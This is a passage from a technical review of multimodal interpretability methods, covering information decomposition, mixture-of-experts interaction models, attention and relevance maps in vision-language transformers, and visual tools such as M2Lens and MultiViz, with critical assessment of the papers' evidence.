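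These three equations have four unknowns. They determine the difference S − R but not S or R separately, so PID needs an extra definition. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. No definition can have all the properties researchers want, because some of those properties contradict each other.

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) brought PID to multimodal learning, using a definition by Bertschinger and others. Under this definition, synergy is the actual total information the modalities give about the answer, minus the smallest total possible when each modality keeps its own relation to the answer but the way the modalities occur together may change.

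PID describes a probability distribution, while the mixed difference describes a model's response to particular inputs, so the two can disagree even for simple functions. In this table, the inputs are independent random bits and all unique information is zero. The PID values in the first three rows come from Liang and colleagues, and those in the last row follow from the same definition.

| Function | Outputs (neither, first, second, both) | Mixed difference | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy (bits) |
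|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

AND and OR have the same PID because swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout turns one into the other, and information doesn't depend on labels. OR has the same pattern as the redundancy model above but contains more synergy than redundancy. A single input of 1 is enough to show that the output is 1, but both inputs are needed to show that it is 0.

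The sum is additive, but two thirds of its information is synergy. An output of 1 could come from either input, and knowing only one input leaves the output uncertain. The split between synergy and redundancy also depends on the data. If the two inputs are always equal, the same sum has 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy.

In *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, Barrett (2014) found the same effect in jointly normal variables, whose relationships are all linear. Suppose two uncorrelated sources each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target. Each source accounts for a quarter of the target's variance, and together they account for half, which is exactly the sum. In bits, however, each source provides 0.21 alone, but together they provide 0.50. Barrett attributes this extra information to the logarithm in the definition of information, so the choice of scale creates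 the interaction, as it does with logits and probabilities.

### PID on real models

Liang and colleagues estimated PID for data sets, and for trained models by replacing the correct labels with the model's predictions. Synergy made up 75% of the information in VQA 2.0 and 83% in CLEVR, which fits how their creators balanced the questions. The largest component matched people's ratings on four of the six data sets they rated. On the humour and sarcasm data sets, the annotators' agreement about synergy was no better than chance.

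The estimated amounts are less reliable than the rankings. On a synthetic data set whose labels depended only on synergy, the reference value was 0.56 bits, but the two estimators gave 0.14 and 0.15. Across the synthetic data sets, additive models had an average synergy of 0.09, compared with 0.33 for a model that multiplies the modalities' features together. The additive models' non-zero score may reflect real synergy, because their predictions can contain it for the same reason the sum does, and turning logits into labels can add more.

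In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied PID to 26 generative models on four multiple-choice data sets. They ran each model with both modalities, then again with the image or the text replaced by random noise that had the same average and spread as real embeddings. A neural estimator computed the PID from the embeddings and the resulting answer probabilities, without using the correct answers.

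Models with more synergy were more accurate on MMBench, a general visual reasoning test, and POPE, which asks whether objects are present (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74). The correlations were weaker on the other two data sets (0.36 and 0.43). Models with more synergy also lost more accuracy on MMBench and POPE when Xiu and colleagues removed the image (correlations of 0.81 and 0.74). This confirms that these models use the image, but removing the image would also lower the accuracy of a model that only added an image score to a text score. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and depend on the noise they used as a stand-in.

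Other papers extend PID or change its terms. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) proposes a way to estimate interactions for single examples, which it describes as an open problem. *GeoPID* (2026) measures synergy by how much more information matched image-text pairs provide about the answer than mismatched ones.

### A model with separate experts

I2MoE builds these categories into the model. For two modalities, it has four fusion networks, called experts: one for each modality's unique information, one for synergy and one for redundancy. Each expert receives both modalities and makes a prediction. Another network weights the experts, and the final output is the weighted sum of their predictions.

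During training, Xin and colleagues also run each expert with one modality replaced by a random vector. A penalty pushes the redundancy expert to keep its output the same and the synergy expert to change it. Each uniqueness expert should keep its output only when its own modality remains.

The connection to PID is loose. An appendix relates the penalties to PID with formulas that compare predictions with the correct label, but the penalties used in training only compare an expert's outputs with one another. An additive expert can also do fairly well on the synergy penalty, because the joint output can differ greatly from both single-modality outputs when the two modalities have opposing effects that nearly cancel. Xin and colleagues report that the experts disagreed on 60% to nearly 100% of test cases, depending on the data set. This shows that the experts differ, but not that each has learned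 its intended role.

Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, extend the design to individual words and patches. Their model, FL-I2MoE, receives one vector per word or patch instead of one per modality. They rank the words and patches by importance to an expert and pair the top ones across modalities. They then estimate each pair's Shapley interaction index in the synergy expert and use a new score, the redundancy gap, in the redundancy expert.

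Let g_u and g_v be the gains from adding unit u or unit v alone to a partly masked input, and g_uv the gain from adding both. If g_max is the larger of g_u and g_v, then

redundancy gap = mean of max(0, min(g_uv, g_max)) / (1 + mean of |g_uv − g_max|),

where the means are over random sets of other visible units.

Kim and colleagues want a high score to mean that either unit alone nearly suffices, but the formula uses only the larger of the two units' gains. It correctly gives 3 for outputs of 0, 3, 3 and 3, and 0 for outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 4. But it also gives 3 for outputs of 0, 3, 0 and 3, where one unit does nothing. Using the smaller gain in the numerator would fix this.

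### Masking the pairs

Kim and colleagues used three data sets: MM-IMDb (film genres from posters and plot summaries), ENRICO (types of app screen from screenshots and simplified layouts) and MMHS150K (hate speech in tweets with images). They formed pairs from the most important 10% of units in each modality, then masked either a random 5% of the pairs or the 5% with the highest scores. The table gives F1 for MM-IMDb and accuracy for the other two, in per cent.

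| Masked pairs | MM-IMDb | ENRICO | MMHS150K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.89 | 54.79 | 70.04 |
| Synergy expert: random | 57.03 | 51.37 | 67.96 |
| Synergy expert: highest scores | 56.00 | 47.95 | 67.98 |
| Redundancy expert: random | 61.36 | 52.40 | 68.39 |
| Redundancy expert: highest scores | 59.32 | 51.71 | 67.45 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that masking high-scoring pairs consistently does more damage than masking random ones. This is true in five of the six comparisons, though most of those differences are small, and there is practically no difference for synergy on MMHS150K. All the ENRICO figures are multiples of 1/292, which suggests a test set of 292 screens. If so, the differences there are 10 screens for synergy and 2 for redundancy. They tested only one trained model per data set, and compared scores across importance levels using just four random sets of visible units per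 pair.

The top pairs may do more damage because they contain more important units. Kim and colleagues argue that the differences reflect the pairs rather than the individual units, because all the units come from the top 10%. But units within that group still vary in importance, and the same researchers found that more important units tend to form higher-scoring pairs.

Masking both units also can't distinguish synergy from redundancy. Removing one unit from a purely synergistic pair does as much damage as removing both, while removing one from a fully redundant pair does none. Extra runs that mask only one unit would therefore provide a much better test.

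FL-I2MoE outperformed the original I2MoE, raising F1 from 60.33 to 67.85 on MM-IMDb and accuracy from 45.43% to 51.26% on ENRICO. Kim and colleagues attribute the gains to the finer units, but they also switched to newer encoders, which could explain much of the improvement. Masking important units reduced FL-I2MoE's performance more than that of an ordinary transformer with the same encoders. Kim and colleagues interpret this as greater faithfulness, but it may only mean that FL-I2MoE relies on fewer units.

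### Can it explain other models?

FL-I2MoE's maps explain only FL-I2MoE itself. The model uses CLIP's image encoder on all three data sets but combines the modalities in newly trained layers, so its interactions reveal little about how CLIP matches images with captions. To use these maps, someone who needs to explain an existing model would have to replace it with FL-I2MoE, which makes sense only if FL-I2MoE is accurate enough.

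Even then, whether each expert captures the interaction it is named after needs checking. Kim and colleagues report the interaction index only for the synergy expert and the redundancy gap only for the redundancy expert, so their results don't show whether the synergy expert contains more synergy than the redundancy expert. The network that weights the experts also takes both modalities as input, so it can create interactions even if every expert is additive. The pair scores miss these interactions because each is computed from a single expert's output.

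Both scores use only a model's outputs for four masked versions of an input, so a user could compute them without experts for any model that accepts masked inputs and returns a score.

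## Attention and relevance maps in vision-language transformers

Scoring word-patch pairs by masking takes many runs of the model. A transformer that mixes text and image already computes a table of attention weights between words and patches every time it runs, so many tools display that table instead, which takes almost no extra computation. These weights are not mixed differences, even though the table looks like a table of pair scores.

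### What a cell of the map contains

At every layer, the transformer holds one vector for each word and each patch. To update a word's vector, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer) computes a query from that vector. It also computes a key and a value from the vector of each patch or word it can draw on. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by a constant, gives a raw score, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, and the layer applies a linear step to the result and adds it to the word's vector.

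Each cell of a cross-modal attention map is one attention weight. A weight of 0.3 between the word "plate" and an image patch means that the patch's value vector gets 30% of the total weight in the average computed for "plate", in that head and layer. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such maps, so most figures show either one chosen head or an average.

*Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual input order in generative models as system instructions, image, question, then the answer so far. Because tokens only influence later ones, image patches never receive information from the question.

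### From weights to interactions

The argument for using these maps as evidence of interaction is that image information can reach the answer in such a model only through attention, so a patch whose weights were all zero couldn't affect the answer. But a larger weight on a patch doesn't imply that the patch has a larger effect, or that the effect is an interaction with the word.

A patch's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and its value, but the map shows only the weight. For example, if one patch has a weight of 0.9 and a value that would add 0.1 to the logit at full weight, it contributes 0.09. If another has a weight of 0.1 and a value that would add 9, it contributes 0.9, ten times as much, even though it looks fainter on the map. Later layers may also not use the head's output.

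An additive model can use attention. For example, the crude skunk classifier can be built as a transformer in which the answer's position always gives a weight of ½ to the caption and ½ to the picture. The smell caption and the skunk picture have values of 4, and the harmless inputs have values of 0. This classifier is still additive, although the attention map shows a weight of ½ on the skunk.

An attention weight is better evidence of a cross-modal interaction if it changes with the question. *MVI-Bench* (2025) divides each patch's attention under the actual question by its attention under a request for a general description of the image. This removes patches that attract attention regardless of the question. The difference between two patches' log ratios is a mixed difference, with the general request as the reference text and one patch as the reference for the other. It therefore detects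 an interaction in the attention weights, but the answer may not depend on that interaction.

Attention maps can also mislead in later layers, where each token's vector already contains information from other tokens. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, set the image tokens' vectors to zero at one layer at a time in seven generative models. This nearly destroyed accuracy at certain early layers but had little effect after about layer 18 to 20. By then, the text positions apparently hold most of the image information the model needs, so a late attention map may highlight patches that no longer matter.

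In LLaVA-1.5 and some other models, accuracy dropped again when Song and colleagues zeroed the image at a layer near the end, which they interpret as the model reviewing the image. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their results. If zeroing the image at layer 25 removes it from all later layers, the model can't review it at layer 29, so accuracy should drop at least as much as when the image is zeroed at layer 29. If the image returns after one layer, a small drop at each late layer doesn't show that the model would do as well with the image removed from all of them.

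They also marked the relevant and distracting regions in 1,000 images containing text. In LLaVA-1.5, attention to the relevant regions rose gradually with depth, but attention to the distracting regions stayed high throughout. To correct for this, they subtract an earlier layer's attention map from the final layer's, which cancels what the two maps share.

### Tests on recent models

Long before these models existed, researchers questioned whether attention explains a model's predictions. *AnswerMap* (2026) cites 2019 studies of text-only models, which found that very different attention weights could give the same prediction.

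Xi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on vision-language models, replacing attention scores in selected layers with random noise. Accuracy hardly changed. For Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, it went from 86.5% to 87.5% on questions about whether an object is present, and from 63.3% to 62.9% on visual mathematics problems. They conclude that much of the learned visual attention is redundant.

The experiment replaced only some of the scores with noise, and a model with random weights everywhere could hardly produce a sentence. But where noise works equally well, a map of the learned weights explains little about why the model is accurate. The unmodified model may still use these weights, and get the same information another way when they are replaced.

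*AnswerMap* compares attention with the model's own pointing. It prompts Qwen3-VL-4B to point to an object in the image, then measures how often the attention map ranks that spot above a random one. Chance is 50%, and attention at the layer selected as best reached only 38%. The paper attributes this to "sink" tokens, which attract a lot of attention but are unrelated to the text. The choice of layer is odd, since the last layer did better, at 46%. Attention reached 63% on the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, so the below-chance result doesn't generalise even within the same model family.

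Medical models give weak correlations too. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, hid one patch of a chest X-ray at a time and compared the effect on the answer with the attention the patch received. The rank correlation was −0.10 for MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and +0.06 for MedGemma on a second set of X-rays, so attention barely predicted which patches mattered. The test may partly explain these weak correlations, because hiding one patch has little effect when its neighbours contain the same evidence. Integrated gradients, which don't use attention weights as scores, also correlated negatively with the size of the effect.

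There is some evidence that attention picks out patches that matter to the model's answer. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. Masking a random 30% would also lower accuracy somewhat, so the drop alone overstates how well attention identifies important patches. They also found almost no correlation between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct (−0.01 over 3,090 examples).

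In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the regions the model attended to lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, while masking random regions as a control lowered it by 6.1. However, these maps come from a dedicated visual grounding component, so the result may not apply to ordinary attention heads.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deeper layers often attend to the right evidence even when the answer is wrong, and that highlighting those regions for the model improves its accuracy. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) also describes cases where attention falls on the right region but the text gives the wrong attribute. These findings suggest that attention maps can help locate relevant evidence but are poor explanations of the answer, because attention can fall on the right object whether the answer is right or wrong.

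Attention also changes with the task, somewhat as human gaze does. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models with the eye movements of people searching a scene or viewing it freely. Attention maps from Qwen and Gemma reproduced the main effect of the task on where people look, but matched people less well than the models' final answers did.

### VL-InterpreT

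*VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive tool for exploring a transformer's attention and hidden states, the vectors it holds after each layer. The user runs a model on a set of examples (100 in the paper) and loads the saved attention and hidden states into the tool. A later version can also run a model live on the user's own text and images.

The tool first shows a grid with one cell per attention head, arranged by layer. Users colour the grid by a statistic, such as the average attention between modalities, or by one they have added themselves. An extra column shows each layer's mean. Selecting a head opens its attention table, which is divided into four blocks: words to words, patches to patches, and one for each direction between the modalities. Selecting a word or a patch produces heatmaps over both the text and the image. The paper labels the two cross-modal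 blocks inconsistently, but the image heatmap for a word shows how much the word attends to each patch.

A separate view plots the hidden states in two dimensions using t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar vectors close together. For a chosen word, the tool marks the nearest image patch from any of the loaded examples, and the user can follow how the nearest patch changes from layer to layer.

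In their main case study, Aflalo and colleagues used KD-VLP, a fusion model, and a film scene in which a girl runs towards a couple in a garden. They picked the head with the highest average cross-modal attention, head 8 in layer 11. Its map for the girl's token highlighted the girl, and its map for "plants" highlighted the plants. In the t-SNE view, the patch nearest to "plants" showed plants in a different photograph. The researchers also measured how closely each head's map for a person matched the person's outline. The average correlation was below 0.1 in early layers and above 0.5 in middle and later ones.

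This is good evidence that the model matches words with objects. It doesn't show that the model's answer depends on those matches, and a head chosen for its strong cross-modal attention may not be typical of the others.

The second case study examines errors. For a question about the colour of someone's attire, the map highlighted white feathers instead of a maroon dress, and the model answered "white". For a question about olives, the map highlighted a yellow vegetable, and the model answered "yellow". The model may have given both wrong answers because it relied on the highlighted objects. Recolouring the feathers and repeating the question would test this explanation for the first error.

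### Relevance propagation

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presents a method that combines attention with gradients and follows information through all the layers. It addresses two of the problems above: attention weights don't show what a head takes from a patch, and later layers work with mixed vectors.

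For each layer, let A be a head's attention table, and let G contain the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each weight in A. The method multiplies the two tables cell by cell, sets negative products to zero, and averages over heads:

Ā = average over heads of max(0, G × A).

In the two-patch example, the gradients are 0.1 and 9, so the products are 0.09 and 0.9. These products are the patches' actual contributions, and the faint patch now gets the higher score.

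The method keeps a running table R of how relevant each original token is to each position. R starts with 1 for each token's relevance to itself and 0 elsewhere. If text and image share one sequence, each layer from first to last updates it by matrix multiplication:

R ← R + Ā R.

Suppose a word attends to an image patch in the first layer with Ā = 0.5. In the second and last layer, the position that produces the answer attends to the word with Ā = 0.4, but not to the patch. The last layer's attention map therefore shows nothing on the patch, but the patch's value in R is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The heatmap is the row of R for the position that produces the answer.

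Models such as LXMERT, which have separate text and image streams, need four tables: R_tt and R_ii within the text and the image, and R_ti and R_it between them. The cross-modal tables start at zero. Attention within the text updates R_tt as above, and also R_ti, because the words may already contain image information. When the text attends to the image, the updates are

R_ti ← R_ti + R̄_ttᵀ Ā R̄_ii

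R_tt ← R_tt + Ā R_it.

The first rule accounts for earlier mixing within each modality. The bars mean that the method rescales the relevance each row has accumulated from attention to sum to 1, then adds back the token's relevance to itself. The second rule covers text information that has passed into the image stream and now returns to the text stream. Matching rules apply when the image attends to the text.

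Chefer and colleagues tested the maps by deleting tokens from 10,000 visual questions. LXMERT kept most of its accuracy when they removed over 80% of its image tokens, starting with the least relevant. In *AnswerMap*'s pointing test on Qwen3-VL-4B, the method scored 66%, compared with 38% for plain attention.

The result is still a first-order attribution. In the crude skunk classifier built from attention, the caption and the skunk each have a weight of ½ and a gradient of 4. Multiplying these gives each a relevance of 2, the same as its Shapley value, and the map can't show whether the two interact. The method also discards negative products, so the map can omit evidence against the answer.

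R_ti has a row for each word and a column for each patch. A positive cell only means that information from the patch passed through the word's position on a route with positive gradients. This can happen in an additive model, as with the table in *Tracing the Evidence*, so R_ti is not a pairwise attribution.

### LVLM-Interpret

*LVLM-Intrepret* [sic] (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) applies these maps to generative models through a chat interface. The user uploads an image, asks a question and inspects the answer. Selecting words in the answer displays their raw attention over the image, and selecting image patches shows how strongly each answer token attends to them. The tool also computes relevancy maps with the method of Chefer and colleagues, and a simple editor lets the user alter the image and ask again.

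Another view, causal interpretation, searches for a small set of image tokens that would change the answer if masked. For the word "yellow" in "The man's shirt is yellow", it takes the 50 image tokens with the most attention, then uses the last layer's attention to estimate which tokens depend on each other once the others are known. It draws the result as a graph around "yellow", and the user chooses how far from "yellow" to search. Since the candidates are chosen by attention, a token with little attention can't appear, however important it is. Masking the selected tokens would have tested the explanation directly, but Ben Melech Stan and colleagues don't report doing so in this example.

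In one case study, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave contradictory answers about the same photograph of a garbage truck, saying that the door was open or closed depending on how the question was phrased. For the words "open" and "closed", the relevance scores were higher for the text than for the image. In a contrasting example, the researchers changed the colour of a man's shirt from yellow to purple and to green. The model's answers changed to match, and the image had higher relevance than the text.

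The model's contradictory answers about the truck are the best evidence that it relied on the wording. The relevance scores are consistent with this and might help users find similar cases they haven't tested, but two examples are too few to show how reliable the scores are for that purpose.

The editor could also support a proper test for interaction. Two questions and two versions of the image give the four combinations needed for a mixed difference. For example, the user could ask about the man's shirt and about his trousers, once with the shirt yellow and once with it green. If the model combines the question with the image correctly, changing the shirt to green should make "green" more likely for the first question but not for the second. The user would need the log-probability of "green" in all four cases, because the written answer may not show smaller changes.

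Newer tools keep the same basic display. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) combines attention across all heads and layers into one map per answer token, for models that answer questions about charts. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) shows attention maps beside the internal concepts that a model activates. Some toolkits leave attention out. The one in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025), for example, trains small classifiers on hidden states instead.

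### When the output is a long answer

Each token of a generated answer has its own map, which explains that token given the tokens before it. The image can also affect a token indirectly, through those earlier tokens. If a model recognises a horse and writes "horse", the next words may depend mainly on that word. Their maps can then assign little relevance to the image, even though the image determined the subject of the sentence.

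Maps for different words can also overlap. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) starts with a raw map, which scores each patch by how strongly its vector points towards the chosen word in the model's output layer. The raw map for "fork" also highlights areas connected with "plate", an earlier word in the context, so the method then corrects for earlier words. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) explains this correction with a caption that mentions a horse and then its rider. The method subtracts a weighted mix of the earlier words' maps from the map for "rider", with weights based on how similar the words are.

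Both papers attribute the overlap to information carried over from earlier words. This can't be the whole explanation in a model that places the image first and lets each token draw only on earlier ones. In such a model, later text doesn't change the patches' vectors or the raw map for "rider". The overlap probably arises because the same patches resemble both words. Since the question also comes after the image, the raw map can't show an interaction between the two.

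Log-probabilities add up over the tokens of an answer, so their mixed differences do too. A word such as "of", which may be nearly certain with or without the image, therefore adds almost nothing to the total. Attention and relevance maps have no such rule for combining tokens, so the designer of a method has to choose how much each token counts.

### GLIMPSE

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) extends relevance propagation to produce one map for a whole answer. It needs one ordinary run of the model, plus one backward pass for each generated token.

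1. Within each layer, it multiplies attention by positive gradients, as before. Instead of averaging the heads equally, it gives more weight to those whose attention is highest where the gradients are large.
2. It weights each layer by the size of its gradients and by a factor that grows with depth, then adds up relevance from the first layer to the last.
3. It averages the tokens' image maps, weighting each token by the model's confidence in it and by its relevance to the question.

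GLIMPSE also colours the question's words, weighting each answer token by its relevance to the image rather than to the question.

With Shen's setting, the depth factor increases by 22% from one layer to the next, so the last 12 layers receive about 91% of its total. The layer weights add up to 1, which also limits how much relevance passes through indirect routes. By the printed formulas, at least 77% of the relevance a token gains through attention comes from tokens it attends to directly. GLIMPSE therefore traces less information through intermediate tokens than the original method does.

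Shen tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using heatmaps that show where people looked to answer the same questions. In the table, the first score is the average value of the method's map where human attention was highest, in standard deviations above the map's mean. The last column summarises the model's remaining confidence in its answer as the top 30% of patches are removed, so lower is better.

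| Map | Score at human focus | Rank correlation with people | Confidence after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.723 |
| Relevance propagation, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 | 0.896 |
| Relevance propagation, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 | 0.719 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 | 0.617 |
| Human attention | – | – | 0.589 |

The original propagation method fails on this much deeper model unless it ignores the early layers. GLIMPSE does best among the automatic methods, and its deletion result is close to the human maps' result. But without the depth factor, its score at the human focus falls from 1.014 to −0.210. The late layers that make its map resemble the human maps may also be the ones that depend least on the image, if the pattern Song and colleagues found holds for this model.

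An earlier study, using a different method and model, found a rank correlation of −0.20 with human attention. Shen finds a correlation of 0.25 and argues from it that vision-language models aren't intrinsically misaligned with people. The comparison shows how much the result can depend on the explainer. However, Shen reports the settings that scored best, and agreement with people was one of the scores, so that agreement isn't independent evidence about where the model finds its answer.

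The heatmaps can also suggest the wrong cause of an error. In one example, the model described a men's restroom as unisex. GLIMPSE's map highlighted the sinks instead of the urinal, and Shen concludes that the model gave too little weight to the urinal. But the model's answer mentions urinals as a reason for calling the room unisex. It had apparently recognised them and drawn the wrong conclusion, which a map of image regions can't show.

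## Interfaces for exploring interactions and internal features

Even one image and caption can produce a table of 5,880 pairwise scores, which is too large to read in full. Every interface therefore shows a selection or a summary, and users need to know what it leaves out. This is harder when users want to understand a model's behaviour on thousands of examples, each with its own table.

### Turning a table of pairs into a picture

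The simplest display lets the user choose one word and colours every patch by its score with that word. In Baniecki and colleagues' example, a photograph of an elephant and a white bird, choosing "elephant" colours the elephant's body and also the word "small", because FIxLIP scores pairs of words too. A full caption needs one map per token, and users can compare the maps only if they share a colour scale. The map also omits the word's own effect. A user who looked only at the map for "bird" would see that FIxLIP links the word to the patch that shows the bird, but not that it gives the word a negative effect, which means that removing the word might even raise the similarity.

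Users can also start from the image. Choosing the bird's patch mainly colours the words "white" and "bird". But most objects cover several patches, so the tool has to add up their scores, and positive and negative scores can cancel out.

Averaging the scores over all the words produces a single heatmap of the image, but it no longer shows which word each patch interacts with. In the cup and plate example, each patch scores 2 with one word and 0 with the other in both the correct and the miswired model. Both patches therefore average 1, and the two models produce identical heatmaps.

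Drawing only the strongest pairs shows which word interacts with which patch. FIxLIP draws stronger pairs with thicker, more opaque lines. This is the best of these displays for finding interactions nobody thought to look for, such as the one between the token "doll" and the printed word "dollar". Baniecki and colleagues comment that the model could be called right for the wrong reasons. The link alone doesn't establish this, because the strongest pair may account for only a small part of the similarity. If the doll covered 20 patches with a score of 0.01 each, they would contribute 0.2 in total, but the tool would still draw a single 0.05 link to the printed word first. Covering the printed word and measuring how far the similarity falls would show how much the model relied on it.

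Picking the strongest pairs also favours pairs whose scores are exaggerated by estimation error. If all 5,880 true scores were zero and the estimates contained only independent random errors, the largest estimate would typically lie nearly four standard errors from zero and would look like a real interaction on the screen.

FIxLIP's third display, after the links and the maps for a chosen unit, shows groups of words and patches. FIxLIP's fitted model assigns a value to any group, and the tool searches for the groups of a given size with the highest or lowest values. In the elephant picture, the group of seven with the highest value is about the elephant. A search that starts from "bird" finds a group of four about the bird, which has a slightly negative effect on the similarity.

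A group can show that several units work together, but not which pairs in it matter. Its members can also change abruptly when its size changes. In a photograph of a man and a child with a pizza, the child belongs to a small group but drops out of a larger one, where the man and the pizza together contribute more. Checking every group would take too long, so the tool adds one unit at a time. This shortcut can miss a word and a patch that help only together, because adding either one alone gains nothing. Baniecki and colleagues say the usability of these displays still needs study.

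### M2Lens: from a data set to a single video

M2Lens, which sorts sentiment predictions into dominance, complement and conflict, starts with a summary of a whole data set and lets the user narrow the view to one video. Wang and colleagues demonstrate it on CMU-MOSEI, which contains 23,454 YouTube clips of people giving their opinions. Three annotators rated the sentiment of each clip from −3 to 3. The models receive the words, 35 measurements of facial muscle movement and 74 measurements of the voice.

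The summary view has three levels. The top level shows the distribution of ratings and errors over all clips. The second level has a plot for each modality, with one dot per clip, placed according to how far that modality raised or lowered the prediction. The third level groups the clips by interaction type and draws each group as a set of barcodes. Each thin bar is one clip, and its colour shows the prediction or the influence of one modality. A line above the bars shows the error.

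Dragging across part of a barcode selects the clips in that part and updates the template and instance views. The template view is a table of templates, which are sets of features that often occur together and strongly influence the predictions, sortable by frequency, importance or error. Clicking a template highlights the matching clips in the projection view, a t-SNE plot of the clips' features. This plot shows language as words, faces as cartoon faces with thicker lines for stronger movement, and voices as fans of coloured sectors. The background is red where errors are large. The instance view lists single clips with the prediction, the correct rating and a transcript coloured by influence. Clicking a row plays the video, with boxes around the most important parts of the face.

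In the first case study, a language researcher examined MulT, a transformer with attention between every pair of modalities. Language had the most influence overall. Among the clips where one modality dominated, the researcher selected a block of negative language scores with large errors. The researcher then sorted the templates by error and found the combination of a pronoun and a particle, which included 21 clips with the word "not". In the clips the researcher inspected, "not" always lowered the prediction, even in a sentence that began "I really like". The model also treated both halves of phrases such as "not bad" as negative. The researcher concluded that MulT handles double negation poorly and suggested training it on more examples.

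This is plausible, but the researcher had selected clips with large errors and negative language scores, so negative words were likely to look harmful in that sample. Comparing errors on all clips that contain "not" with errors on the rest would show whether negation is a general weakness. Running the sentence with both words of "not bad", with each word alone, and with neither would test whether the model combines the two.

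The researcher also looked at clips where the face dominated and found that the features for joy and sadness often appeared together, with small errors. Judging from the videos, this seems to happen because very expressive faces move the muscles associated with both emotions.

In the second case study, another language researcher examined EF-LSTM, an older recurrent network that joins the three modalities' features at each word. Voice had the most influence on its predictions. Language raised every prediction slightly, but no word scored above 0.1, and the tool highlighted neither "fantastic" nor "excellent". The researcher concluded that the model had learned no sentiment from the text and attributed this to the simple way it joins the features. A fault in training or in the text input could produce the same results. Swapping transcripts between clips would at least confirm that the model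 ignores them. High pitch always lowered the prediction, even when speakers sounded enthusiastic. The researcher thought that removing pitch might improve accuracy, but Wang and colleagues do not report testing this.

Each of these findings concerns a single modality: negation in text, facial expressions, or vocal pitch. The interaction groups helped the researchers choose which clips to inspect, but neither case study found an effect that depended on a combination of modalities. Such an effect would be hard to show in M2Lens because it gives each feature a single Shapley value.

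The two researchers and a software engineer each explored the tool for 50 minutes and said it took about 20 minutes to grasp. They liked the summary view best, and two of them found the instance view a little complex. They asked for ways to save their steps, compare models side by side and correct the data, since some large errors came from transcripts that didn't match the video. Computing the Shapley values took about 25 minutes for 2,000 clips.

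### MultiViz: features inside the model

MultiViz adds a view of the features inside the model. Liang and colleagues divide a prediction into four stages: the importance of units within each modality, the interactions between modalities, the internal features that represent them, and the combination of those features into an answer.

The overview page shows the first two stages as heatmaps. For visual questions, LIME and DIME generate these heatmaps. A small graph beside them links the answer to five internal features, and clicking a feature opens its page.

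Each feature is one number in the model's second-to-last layer. The last layer computes each answer's logit as a weighted sum of these numbers, so the mixed difference of a logit is the same weighted sum of the features' mixed differences. Any cross-modal interaction in the logits must therefore already exist in the features, which makes the features a good place to look for interactions.

The feature page first shows which parts of the current image and question activate the feature. Below, it shows the data set examples that activate the feature most, usually three, with similar heatmaps. For one feature, the heatmaps highlighted the words "counter", "countertop" and "wall", and users labeled it a detector of questions about materials. Without the highlighting, the same examples could have suggested a detector of "what" questions or household objects. Even with highlighting, a label based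 on the most extreme examples can be too narrow, because the feature may respond moderately to many other things.

The feature heatmaps on the pages for visual questions come from applying LIME to one modality at a time, so they don't show whether a feature needs the text and image together or just adds their contributions. The paper's general design allows interaction methods here, and applying DIME to the feature's value would distinguish these cases.

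To choose which features to display, Liang and colleagues fit a simplified version of the last layer. If M contains the features of N examples and y the target values for an answer, they choose the weights β that minimise

‖Mβ − y‖² / 2N + λ₁‖β‖₁ + λ₂‖β‖₂².

The first term measures the error. The λ₁ term penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero, while the λ₂ term discourages large weights. Fitting this model for LXMERT on VQA 2.0 took over 72 hours on one GPU.

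The graph shows the five features with the largest weights for the answer, so every example with the same answer gets the same five. Some of them may be irrelevant to the example on the screen. A feature with a weight of 3 and a value of 0 contributes nothing, whereas one with a weight of 1 and a value of 4 contributes 4. For some rare answers among the more than 3,000 in VQA 2.0, such as "abstract", every weight is zero and the five displayed features are random. For yes-or-no questions, the features in this layer overlap too much to interpret, and Liang and colleagues recommend using earlier layers.

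### The swapped colours in LXMERT

The best-known result from MultiViz is the discovery of a bug in a widely used version of LXMERT. Liang and colleagues ran the model on 110,000 validation questions and fitted a linear model to predict from LXMERT's internal features whether each answer was wrong. Three people then inspected the five features that most strongly indicated an error, using the feature pages. Two of the five consistently responded to questions about colour.

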